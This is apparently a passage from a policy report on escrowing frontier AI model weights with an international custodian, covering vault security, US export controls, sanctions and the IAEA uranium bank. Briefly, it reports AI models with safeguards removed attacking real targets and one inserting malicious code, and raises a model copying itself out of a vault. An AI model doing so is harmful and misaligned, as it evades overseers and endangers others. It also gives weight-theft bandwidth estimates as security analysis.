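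### Office networks and vaults

The record supports a pessimistic view of an international custodian. International bodies have small budgets relative to the enemies they attract. The IAEA's entire regular budget is somewhat over €400 million a year, about half of what Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker might spend on one operation. Offices in many countries give intruders more ways in, and governments that spy on one another all expect their nationals to be on the staff. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that even an American company can vet its employees well enough for SL5 without government help. An international body would find it harder still, since no single government could vet everyone to the satisfaction of the others, and some recruits may be loyal to the state that proposed them. In 2022, Dutch intelligence reported that it had stopped a Russian officer with a false Brazilian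 identity from starting an internship at the International Criminal Court.

But the record doesn't show that international organisations are worse at security than anyone else. RAND lists Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. The Red Cross noticed its intruders in 70 days, when the average for data breaches was 212, according to IBM figures it cited. A fair comparison would need the number of serious attempts against each kind of organisation, which nobody has. RAND's experts also said that most of the sophisticated state operations they knew of had never become public, so the record is incomplete for international organisations and others alike.

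More importantly, nearly all these intrusions were into office systems. Office staff have to exchange email with strangers, receive visitors and share files with colleagues abroad. The Red Cross servers existed so that dozens of national societies could use them. A vault for weights needs no email, web browser or link to a field office. It can be a single room containing a few machines that do one job.

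The custodian also has less to protect than an AI company. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended RAND's framework to the research ideas behind AI models, which are scattered through code, documents and people's heads, and which an employee can give away in a short conversation. The custodian can keep the weights in one place, and the accompanying software contains some of the company's ideas, but far fewer than the company's laboratories do.

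Strict security rules would also disrupt a custodian's work less than an AI company's. Some of RAND's experts wanted companies to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, but others called that unworkable. A custodian with a staff of twenty could easily meet that limit. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI companies may see security as slowing development, especially if their competitors spend less on it. A custodian has no competitors and no research or product launches to delay, even if its staff need an hour and two signatures to open a cabinet.

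Isolation still does not guarantee that the weights are safe. Around 2010, the Stuxnet program damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. However, Stuxnet's makers only had to get a small program in, whereas a thief would have to copy out a very large file, which the custodian can slow down.

If the only cable out of the vault carried one megabit per second, copying the two-terabyte model from the previous section would take 185 days. The same cable could serve 500 people at once, because 500 answers at 50 tokens a second and about four bytes a token need only 0.8 megabits per second. With 50,000 users, the custodian would need a hundred times the capacity, and a thief who controlled the whole system could copy the weights in less than two days. A small emergency service is therefore much easier to protect than a national one. Compressing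 the weights would shorten either time. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits, with some calling them incredibly useful and others ineffective.

None of this protects a key. A 32-byte key would pass through the same cable in a fraction of a millisecond, and an insider could memorise it. If the beneficiary already stores the encrypted weights, someone who has copied that file needs only the key. The custodian of a whole key should keep it inside a tamper-resistant device that uses the key but never reveals it. An equivalent device for weights would return the model's answers without ever releasing the model. RAND called for something like it to be developed in 2024. It was still listed as a goal in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), which reports the views of more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. They ranked it eighth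 in importance among all the priorities for AI security.

Running the model in a crisis would undo some of the vault's advantages. Users in the beneficiary state would need to reach it, probably over the internet, and RAND did not believe in 2024 that standard products could defend an internet-connected system against a capable and determined state. The protected chips described earlier help, but Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their security promises, so the custodian would have to supply the guards. The model itself could also become a threat from inside, and the SL5 draft does not yet contain specific measures against an AI system copying itself out.

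A custodian that only stores weights offline could plausibly become better protected than the companies that made them. A custodian that runs the models for a whole country would be doing the same work as those companies, probably with less experience, and would be unlikely to match their SL3.

### How the IAEA protects safeguards data

The IAEA already holds secrets for states that distrust one another. Its inspectors collect nuclear plant designs and records of nuclear material, including information that is commercially valuable or would help a saboteur. The agency keeps this safeguards information on a separate internal network and limits access to staff who need it. It said that neither the 2012 theft nor the 2013 infection had touched safeguards data. That is encouraging, but it rests on the agency's own investigation, and an intruder who had reached the separate network would have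 had good reason to hide the breach.

States have not relied on these precautions alone. The agency can best protect the most sensitive designs by not possessing them. Under the standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, a state can ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises instead of sending the documents to Vienna, as long as the inspectors can come back and look at them again.

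A weight custodian could adopt the separate network but not the exemption. If the weights stayed on the company's premises, the depositor's government could stop the custodian from entering during a cutoff, when the beneficiary would need the weights. The nearest substitute is for the custodian to store encrypted weights while others hold the key shares.

Stolen safeguards data would also do less harm than stolen weights. A stolen plant design is useful to only a few specialists, and the plant's owner can change some of its security measures after the theft. Anyone with enough chips can use stolen weights. A record like the IAEA's of protecting confidential files would count in a custodian's favor, but guarding weights is a harder job.

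### Cheaper attacks in 2026

RAND wrote its lists of protective measures when finding an unknown software flaw took rare skill. By 2026, AI models could do much of that work. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* notes that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), based on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individual attackers. The attackers in those cases used Anthropic's weaker models, and the company found no malicious use of Fable or Mythos.

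RAND defined each security level by the attackers it should stop, then listed the measures. If a criminal gang can now do what only an intelligence agency could do in 2024, the SL3 measures from 2024 no longer provide SL3. Under an escrow contract that only prescribes those measures, the custodian would remain compliant while becoming less secure. The contract should name the class of attacker the custodian must stop and require regular tests by experts who imitate that class using current AI models.

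The motive for theft may also grow. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects stealing weights to become more attractive as it blocks other ways to obtain its models' abilities, for example by checking customers more carefully and making it harder to train a rival model on its models' outputs. A government would have a similar motive if its supplier had cut it off and it had no claim on an escrow.

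The UN and the Red Cross both updated software late, a failing that becomes more dangerous when AI can find and exploit flaws quickly. An isolated vault is less exposed, because an attacker has to reach the flawed software before exploiting it. But every refresh brings new software into the vault along with the weights, and that software may already be compromised. In July 2026, Britain's AISI ran a test 122 times on several models, with safeguards removed and internet access allowed. In ten runs the models acted against real targets, and in the most serious case one tried to slip malicious code into a public software project.

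The custodian should therefore run as little software as possible and inspect each delivery before it enters the vault. If a model deposited earlier is good at finding flaws, the custodian could use it to look for them in the new software. The depositor would have to permit this in the contract, and someone would still have to check the model's work.

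## Pressure from the host state and the depositor's government

A government can sometimes get what it wants from a custodian by sending a letter, without breaking into the vault. We can define a custodian's exposure to pressure as the easiest measure that would make it fail, together with the time that measure takes to work. A custodian that would give in only to an armed raid has little exposure, while one that would fail if it lost its bank account is exposed to any government with influence over its bank.

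### Channels of pressure

| Channel | Who can apply it | Likelier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Court orders and seizure | The host state; any state with power over a company that stores the weights | Either |
| Export licensing | The depositor's government; the governments of chipmakers | Wrongful refusal |
| Sanctions on staff | Mainly the United States and the EU, since most banks need dollars or euros | Wrongful refusal |
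| Withdrawal of software or banking services | Suppliers, under orders or out of caution | Wrongful refusal |
| Refusal of visas | The host state; the depositor's government | Wrongful refusal, after months of missed tests |
| Funding cuts | Whoever pays the custodian | Wrongful refusal, or wrongful release if the guards go unpaid |
| Force | The host state's police; a great power's armed forces or saboteurs | Either |

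Most of these channels lead to a wrongful refusal, because refusing only requires the custodian to do nothing. To cause a wrongful release, a government has to make someone use a key, and the host state is best placed to do that. Its police can detain the engineers, and its intelligence service may want the model.

An international custodian's legal immunity would not protect the companies that serve it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order an American cloud company to hand over data it controls in any country. If the custodian kept a readable backup with such a company, a court could obtain the weights that way.

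A government can put slow pressure on a custodian by refusing visas or cutting funding. In 2019 the United States revoked the visa of Fatou Bensouda, then prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. A custodian whose engineers couldn't enter the United States would have trouble inspecting a depositor's systems there. In 2011, after UNESCO admitted Palestine, the United States stopped paying its 22% share of the organization's budget. A custodian can avoid funding cuts if its founders pay in advance. At a 4% return, a $100 million endowment would provide $4 million a year, enough for a small staff and a few servers, though not for a national service.

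### American export controls on weights held abroad

The most likely depositors are American, so the most important rules are the US Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them. Lawyers call the bureau BIS, but it is unrelated to the Bank for International Settlements.

Sending weights to a custodian abroad is almost certainly an export. The US Commerce Department has long treated shipping code out of the country, or offering it for download abroad, as an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. But many exports need no licence, depending on the item's category, destination and recipient.

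The Biden administration created category 4E091 for model weights in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The category covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models.

Commerce formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed 4E091. Two accounts date the rule's end too early. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* puts the rescission in May 2025, and Rozenshtein dates it to President Trump's return to office that January. In May 2025 Commerce announced only that it would not enforce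 the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, Congress's audit office found that the rule was still legally in effect (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)).

During the June cutoff, the export-control category for model weights existed in law, but Commerce did not enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) had warned exporters of covered weights that they could face legal risk over that period because the limitation period is five years. The category has not existed since November, so an American company could probably deposit weights legally in a friendly country without a licence, as long as no other control applied.

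Relying on that would be unwise. The June order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell one company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the regulation an odd basis for an order that covered every foreign national. But Anthropic had only about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The head of the export-control bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Because a deposit's licence requirements could change within a day, a careful company would get written permission first.

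Releasing the weights is a separate transaction. American-origin software remains subject to the regulations abroad, so sending it from Iceland to Sweden is a "reexport", and giving it to a new user inside Iceland is an "in-country transfer". The June order seems to have covered both. A group of House members read it that way in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the letter that later eased the order lifted the licence requirement for exports, reexports and in-country transfers to listed organisations. An Icelandic custodian with a copy of Mythos 5 would have needed Washington's permission to release it to Sweden just after Washington had ended Sweden's access.

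When it deposits the weights, the company could apply for a licence to release them later, but the US Commerce Department can suspend or revoke a licence without notice. A treaty or an act of Congress would be harder to undo, though a later act of Congress could override either.

Encrypting the weights does not necessarily exempt them from export controls. Since 2016, storing unclassified, end-to-end encrypted software abroad has not counted as an export if certain conditions are met. One condition is that no third party receives the means of decryption, and a custodian who holds the whole key probably counts as a third party. Handing over the key requires the same permission as handing over the software. It is unclear whether a single key share counts as a means of decryption.

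If the custodian runs the model instead, it has a better legal argument. Wiley reports that Commerce has historically not treated foreigners' use of software on an American server as an export if they receive no code. By the same reasoning, a custodian that lawfully holds the weights would not be exporting anything by letting Swedish users query the model. However, Commerce's opinions concerned servers in the United States, and its June order restricted access as well as the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on Commerce's authority to restrict access, and a company sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the order a week later. Congress could also change the law. In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access.

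The US government can also intervene through the custodian's chips. Under the November rule, chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Chips in any country also need a licence if they are for a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 760 NVIDIA H100 chips, at about 15,800 units each. Few of the embargoed countries would be beneficiaries of an American model, but a custodian that rented out its idle machines would have to check its customers.

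None of this allows American officials to remove a file from a vault in Iceland. The US government can punish the custodian afterwards by prosecuting staff who come within its reach, or by putting the custodian on the Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. It can also sanction foreigners who stay out of its reach.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries individuals for war crimes and other atrocities. The United States is not a member. In February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, President Trump authorised sanctions on the court's officials. The United States sanctioned the prosecutor, Karim Khan, that month, four judges in June, two more judges and both deputy prosecutors in August, and another two judges in December. By the end of 2025, eight of the court's 18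 judges were under sanctions.

The sanctions freeze any assets the officials have in the United States and bar Americans from providing them with services. Foreign companies often comply too, because they fear losing access to American banks and customers. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told Le Monde that companies such as Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. The host state, the Netherlands, supported the court but could not restore these services.

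In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, that his British bank accounts were blocked, and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. But it acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court during a process that ended in the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both statements could be true, since Khan could lose his mailbox while the court kept its contract. As RUSI describes it, Microsoft's pledge to go to court concerns government orders to suspend its services, so it would not obviously help an individual under sanctions.

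Reuters reported in September 2025 that the court was preparing for worse. The court had paid salaries in advance for the rest of the year and was looking for alternatives to its bank and software suppliers. In October, about eight months after the first sanctions, it confirmed to the German newspaper Handelsblatt that it would replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company.

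The International Criminal Court kept working despite US sanctions. On 15 December 2025, its appeals judges rejected an Israeli challenge to its investigation. Three days later, the United States sanctioned two judges who had voted with the majority, citing their votes as a reason. The sanctions made the judges' lives difficult but did not change the ruling.

A custodian might withstand sanctions less well than the court. Judges have fixed terms and public reputations to defend, while an engineer with a mortgage could resign. The Associated Press reported that six senior officials had left the court over the sanctions, and a custodian with a staff of twenty could hardly function after losing six. A custodian also relies more on its equipment. A judge can write a ruling on any computer, but a custodian can't run a frontier model without a data centre, and eight months is far too long to wait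 for a replacement in an emergency. Releasing a key is more like issuing a ruling, because a few authorised people can do it in a few hours with little help from suppliers.

### SWIFT and its members

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by the banks that use it, carries the messages with which banks arrange international payments. It has repeatedly cut members off, although an institution owned by its users might be expected to protect their access.

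In early 2012, the US Congress was considering sanctions against SWIFT over its Iranian members. The EU then prohibited SWIFT, which had to obey EU law, from serving sanctioned Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected about 30 of them. It reconnected most of them after the 2015 nuclear agreement. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks and later others, including Sberbank, the country's largest.

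The events of 2018 are more worrying for a custodian. The United States had left the nuclear agreement and restored its sanctions on Iran. The EU wanted trade to continue and prohibited European companies from complying with those sanctions. SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks anyway, calling the step regrettable but necessary for the stability of the financial system. The host state's support was not enough, because most of SWIFT's members needed access to dollars far more than they needed Iranian customers.

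A custodian whose owners depend on the depositor's government would have the same weakness. If twenty states owned it and the US government threatened all of them over releasing the weights to one, the other nineteen would have a reason to refuse. They wouldn't have to break the rules openly, because they could keep asking for more expert opinions until the crisis was over.

The location of the machines matters too. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain records from SWIFT's data centre in Virginia. SWIFT later reorganised its network so that it no longer kept copies of intra-European messages there.

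### Retaking or destroying the deposit

Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option they discuss is a different kind of escrow, in which the United States would place money, chips or other assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its word. They consider this speculative and politically unlikely.

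Holding United States assets to deter it from attacking presents three difficulties. If the United States gets the assets back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to attack. Choosing the amount is also hard, because a sum large enough to deter an attack may be politically impossible, and a sum that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country that powerful AI has made rich. Finally, a United States with powerful AI might take the assets back by force.

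Only the danger of force applies directly to escrowed weights. The depositor needs nothing back, so nobody has to wait for a return date or set an amount. As models improve, the weights become more valuable to the beneficiary, but the depositor's government also has more reason to block their release.

Patell and Guest suggest that the third party could partly guard against force by destroying the assets as soon as it sees the United States attacking a rival. The United States would then have to strike the rival and the escrow at the same time, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. In a weight escrow, however, destroying the deposit would give the attacker what it wants. The company still has the model, so its government only needs to make the copy unusable rather than retake it, and might do so through untraceable sabotage.

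Releasing the weights automatically if someone attacks the vault might deter an attack. But a false alarm could cause a release that nobody could reverse, and a beneficiary that wanted the weights early would have a reason to fake an attack. It would be safer to store encrypted copies in several countries and keep the key shares elsewhere. An attacker would then have to destroy every copy, or enough key shares to prevent decryption.

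Another of their ideas could strengthen a weight escrow. The United States could keep AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely, knowing that the country could seize them if Washington broke its commitments. Weights alone give a custodian no such leverage. But if the escrow agreement also covered an American-owned data centre in the host state, a cutoff would put those chips at risk of seizure, and the custodian could then use them to run the model. The host state would still have to be willing to seize American property during a dispute with Washington.

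### Can a custodian outlast a great power?

Probably no custodian can outlast a determined great power. If the custodian replaces its software, the government can pressure its bank, and if it finds another bank, the government can threaten its host state. If that fails, the government can resort to sabotage or force. The SWIFT case shows that a great power may not have to go nearly so far.

But few cutoffs would come from a government so determined. The June order was a letter from one department, and the government withdrew it after 18 days. With a working escrow, the letter alone would not have kept the model from the allies. Washington would also have had to stop a foreign institution from releasing it, probably with help from other departments or the host state. That would have taken time and given opponents at home and abroad a chance to object. Patell and Guest similarly argue that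 their own scheme can be useful even if the commitment is imperfect, because a rival unsure of American intentions may need only some reassurance.

However, publicity alone has a poor record. The day after the order against the International Criminal Court, 79 countries issued a joint statement supporting the court, but the United States later sanctioned more of its officials. The Iranian banks lost their access in 2018 despite the EU's objections. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Voters might care more about a promise to an ally, but relying on that to protect an escrow would be risky.

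An escrow is more likely to deter a cutoff if it makes the cutoff useless. Suppose a government values cutting off an ally at 10 and expects to lose 4 in sales and goodwill, for a net gain of 6. If the escrow always works, the ally keeps the model and the government loses 4. If the government can block the release half the time by spending another 2 on threats and diplomacy, its expected result is 5 − 4 − 2, a loss of 1, so the cutoff still isn't worthwhile.

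If the government can block the release nine times out of ten with a phone call, without penalty, it gains 5, almost as much as with no escrow. If it values the cutoff at 100 because it believes the model is a weapon, even the harder block yields 50 − 4 − 2, or 44. With these made-up numbers, an escrow prevents cutoffs when the stakes are modest and the custodian is hard to stop, but it does little in a war or a serious security scare.

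Releasing the key to the beneficiary protects better against a great power than having the custodian run the model. Once the beneficiary has the key, pressure on the custodian comes too late to prevent its release. A custodian that runs the model has to withstand pressure until the dispute ends, and so do its suppliers and host state.

A quick release leaves little time to check whether the claim is valid, but a longer check gives governments more time to apply pressure. The contract could set a deadline, for example five days, after which the custodian must release the key unless a named panel finds the claim invalid. Delay would then favour the beneficiary, so the depositor's government would have to persuade the panel rather than slow it down. The depositor would accept a greater risk of wrongful release, and its government might refuse to license the deposit on those terms.

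## An international agency on the pattern of the IAEA

A custodian set up by treaty can resist pressure with legal defences that a private company lacks. States would jointly create such an agency and set its mandate and budget. It would have legal personality, so it could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. A permanent technical staff, the secretariat, would do the daily work. In debates about AI, the usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna.

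### Inspecting and supplying

The IAEA carries out inspections, known as safeguards work, and supplies nuclear material to its members. When President Eisenhower proposed such an agency in December 1953, he was thinking mainly of supply. Governments would hand over uranium from their stockpiles, and the agency would store, guard and distribute it for peaceful use. The IAEA's statute still allows this, but countries with uranium to sell preferred to deal directly with customers, and for half a century the agency supplied very little.

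People who call for an "IAEA for AI" nearly always mean an inspectorate, but a weight custodian would need the IAEA's other role, as a supplier. Unlike an inspector, who visits material that belongs to someone else, a supplier has to own the material, maintain it and decide who gets it. Experience of inspection might still help a custodian check whether a beneficiary state was keeping to the terms of a release. The IAEA took on the supplier's role in earnest only in 2019, when it opened a uranium bank in Kazakhstan. The bank is the closest precedent for weight escrow because no other international agency holds goods for states whose suppliers have cut them off.

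### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

Most reactors need uranium with a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium has. Enrichment plants raise that share from 0.7% to between 3% and 5%, producing low-enriched uranium (LEU). The same plants can also make material for bombs. A country that worries about its foreign fuel supply has a good reason to build its own enrichment plant, and an international reserve of LEU was meant to weaken that reason.

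Sam Nunn, a former US senator, proposed a bank of low-enriched uranium (LEU) to the IAEA in September 2006 on behalf of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. According to NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* (2017), the investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million if governments added $100 million within two years and the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the plan. Buffett later agreed to three one-year extensions. The United States gave $49.54 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. The European Union pledged up to €24.4 million. Kazakhstan added $400,000, and NTI's *IAEA LEU Bank Donors* also lists €10,000 from a transport industry body. NTI quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA when Nunn made the offer, as wanting states to have fuel "free from any political manipulation". A government that lost Mythos 5 in June 2026 might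 have wanted the same for AI.

The bank holds 90 tonnes of LEU in 60 steel cylinders. According to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, this is typically enough to fill the core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor once, or to reload part of it three times. That would power a large city for about three years. The world had around 440 working reactors in 2021, so the bank could supply one plant but not a region. The pledges covered the set-up and the estimated running costs until 2036.

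Kazakhstan was the only country that offered to host the bank. It had given up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union, and its Ulba Metallurgical Plant had decades of experience with uranium. Under the host agreement, IAEA's *Accord entre l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique et le gouvernement* (2017), the IAEA owns the uranium, the plant runs the store, and Kazakh authorities are responsible for safety and security. Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or confiscate the uranium, or obstruct its movement. IAEA staff can enter at any time and fit their own locks and seals. The IAEA pays one euro a year, and Kazakhstan bears the direct cost of storage. The agreement took effect on 31 January 2017 and renews automatically every ten years unless one side gives a year's notice.

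A weight custodian would want most of these terms from its host state, but some details would be dangerous. In an emergency, Kazakh officials may enter without the IAEA's consent. It would be hard for them to remove a cylinder containing a tonne and a half of uranium, but an official who entered a weight vault on the pretext of a fire might leave with a copy of a key. The full text, in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016), protects IAEA officials from arrest unless they are Kazakh citizens. A weight custodian should therefore avoid giving key shares to citizens of the host state.

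The agreement also works slowly. The IAEA must give Kazakhstan at least 90 days' notice of any export. That is workable for a reactor that refuels every year or two, but the June cutoff of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Three arbitrators decide disputes between the two sides, and an uncooperative party could delay their appointment for about a year.

Kazakhstan has no ocean port, so the IAEA needs its neighbours' help to ship the uranium out and has signed transit agreements with Russia and China. Jawerth reports that the first delivery, from the French company Orano, went by truck to a French port, by ship to Russia and then by train, and took more than four weeks. The IAEA expects to use the same route for a state that requests fuel, but if Russia had caused the shortage, the agency might have to rely on China. Weights are clearly easier to release, because a decryption key can be sent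 across any border in a short message.

### Conditions for release

The bank is a last resort. The IAEA sets five conditions:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant.
- The state cannot get LEU on the market, from another state or by any other means.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which also covers the LEU it would receive.
- The IAEA's latest safeguards report concluded that the state had not diverted declared nuclear material.
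- The Board is not considering any safeguards problem in that state.

The Director General decides whether a request meets the conditions and keeps the Board informed. The state must pay the full cost of restocking the bank and may use the uranium only as fuel for a power reactor. It needs the IAEA's consent to enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it on.

None of the conditions requires the Director General to establish a supplier's motive. This would be very useful in a case like the June order, which Washington called a matter of national security and Europeans saw as a cutoff. Under a similar rule, the custodian would determine only whether the EU had lost the model and could not get an equivalent elsewhere. A depositor would object that a genuine safety recall could then trigger the release of a faulty model. The IAEA doesn't face this difficulty, because a supplier's decision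 to stop selling uranium doesn't suggest that the uranium in the bank is defective.

"Nothing equivalent elsewhere" would also need a definition. A reactor can use any uranium that meets the specification, but two AI models are never quite interchangeable. A custodian could compare models on tests chosen in advance and require, for example, that the best available substitute solve at least ten percentage points fewer of the problems than the escrowed model. Without a definition, a depositor's government could always point to a free model and claim that the beneficiary had an alternative.

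The fifth condition is easy to abuse. A state loses its claim while the Board is still considering a complaint, so governments with influence on the Board could block a rival without any finding of wrongdoing. A weight escrow would do better to suspend a claim only after a finding, and to set a deadline for reaching one.

Nobody is known to have drawn on the bank. Its operator said that no one had requested uranium since the bank became fully operational in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. NTI does not regard this as a failure, because a country that forgoes enrichment and buys all its fuel on the market has received the assurance it needed. That is a fair argument, but it makes the bank's success hard to measure. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, ruled out enrichment as national policy while helping to pay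 for the bank. The lack of requests also means that the release procedure has never been tested in a real dispute.

Even so, Kazakhstan may have gained a reputation as a custodian. In June 2026, RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported that the country had come up as a possible holder of Iran's uranium under a deal between Tehran and Washington.

### The dispute over the right to enrich

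Many developing countries suspected that the bank was meant to keep them from enriching uranium. Some early fuel bank proposals had required recipients to give up enrichment. In November 2009, eight states, including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, voted against a related Russian plan, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*.

The G77 (2010), a group of developing countries, put its objections to the IAEA's Board just before the vote on NTI's plan. It insisted that worries about proliferation must not restrict any state's right to a national fuel cycle, including enrichment. It also objected to a "donor-driven decision" and wanted donor governments to have no influence over the rules. The group pointed out that a factory has to turn LEU into pellets and rods for a particular type of reactor before it can be used as fuel, and that the plan did not guarantee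 such a factory. It asked who would pay compensation if someone blocked a delivery, and what would happen when the voluntary contributions ran out.

The bank's supporters responded by writing the right to enrich into the plan, so that a state could have a claim on the bank without giving up its right to develop a national fuel cycle. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* reports that 28 of the Board's 35 members voted in favour, none voted against, six abstained and Pakistan was absent. The supporters had also lobbied harder than in 2009, and some of the strongest opponents had since left the Board. Iran, which was not on the Board, still called the bank "a new problem", according to Fox News' *IAEA board approves nuclear fuel bank*.

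The reply answered the legal objection better than the political one. A US official told Horner that nonproliferation was the paramount reason for American support. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister quoted in NTI's history, said the bank should remove the main excuse for building enrichment plants at home. A country could keep its right to enrich, but using that right might now look suspicious. An IAEA official responded to the question of fabrication by saying that making fuel rods was less sensitive than enrichment and could come later. Others pointed out that reactors use too many kinds of fuel for one stockpile to serve them all.

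A weight escrow would probably provoke the same suspicion. European governments that want to train their own frontier models could interpret it as a message that they no longer need to, because their access is safe. The treaty should state that a claim on the escrow does not require a beneficiary to stop developing models or to avoid using another country's models. The G77's point about fabrication applies even more strongly to weights, because they are useless without chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count that found public cloud data centres with AI chips in only 30 countries.

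### What carries over from uranium to weights

The division of roles carries over well to model weights. An agency can legally own the deposit, hire a contractor to look after it, and rely on a host state that has promised not to touch it. The release rules also carry over, because the Board approved them before any crisis and left individual decisions to one official. This avoids a vote that would make each member choose publicly between the beneficiary and the depositor's government.

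The IAEA bought the uranium from two companies after an open tender, and the sellers had no further involvement with it. A weight custodian probably could not become the owner in the same way, because an AI company would be unlikely to sell outright the frontier model that earns its income. The company might instead license a copy, under conditions that its government could help to write.

A bigger problem is that weights may lose most of their advantage over free models within months, so a weight agency would need new deposits, and its suppliers' cooperation, several times a year. The IAEA needed its suppliers' cooperation only once. It bought its LEU in 2018 and 2019 and can expect to use the same material in 2036. Maintenance consists largely of keeping the store safe and having the cylinders recertified for transport.

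If the IAEA released low-enriched uranium to the wrong state, that state would get at most one core load and would have to enrich it much further to make a bomb. A reactor would use up the fuel, and inspectors could count what remained. The IAEA can enforce its ban on passing the material to others because uranium is hard to duplicate. A similar ban for model weights, which are easy to copy, would be nearly unenforceable unless the agency ran the model itself.

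On the other hand, a weight escrow cannot run out. If two countries needed a full core of uranium in the same month, the bank could help only one of them. When the June order cut off every foreign country at once, a custodian could have sent the same weights to every country entitled to them, although there would have been a shortage of chips to run them on.

The payment rule needs changing too. The IAEA charges a buyer enough to restock its uranium bank, which discourages frivolous requests and protects the next customer. Another copy of the weights costs almost nothing, so charging only for replacement would do little to discourage such requests. A custodian could instead charge the company's normal subscription price and hold the money until the company's government allowed the company to accept it. A beneficiary would then save nothing by claiming early, and the company would lose less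 from a release.

The IAEA has also approved two other kinds of fuel guarantee. Russia keeps a reserve of LEU at Angarsk in Siberia, and Britain led a plan under which governments promise not to interrupt commercial enrichment contracts. The AI equivalents would be an American vault holding weights for allies, or an American promise not to repeat the June order. Both would be quicker to set up than an international agency. But both would depend on the American government, and the beneficiaries want insurance against that government changing its mind.

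### Proposals for an IAEA for AI

The best-known proposals would create inspectors and regulators. In 2023, three leaders of OpenAI called for something like an IAEA for superintelligence, which would inspect systems, require audits and test whether companies met safety standards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify states whose regulation met common standards. Other states could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries. Neither body would hold weights for states that lost access.

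*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives an International AI Agency two mandates. The first is to promote research, access and the sharing of benefits, and the second is to develop safeguards and monitor compliance. Custody could fit under the first mandate, but Belfield's five steps towards the agency concern model testing, cooperation between national institutes, safeguards and inspections of data centres. The main reward for states that comply is permission to import advanced chips. Belfield expects that independent testers may need the weights themselves. This could give an agency practice in handling weights, though testing a model is a different purpose from keeping it for someone else.

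Belfield also discusses a US-led partnership with allies that would train frontier models in highly secure facilities. The partnership would hold the weights of models it had developed itself. An ally might have a stronger claim to the weights as a partner than as a customer, but it would still depend on the US government's willingness to share them.

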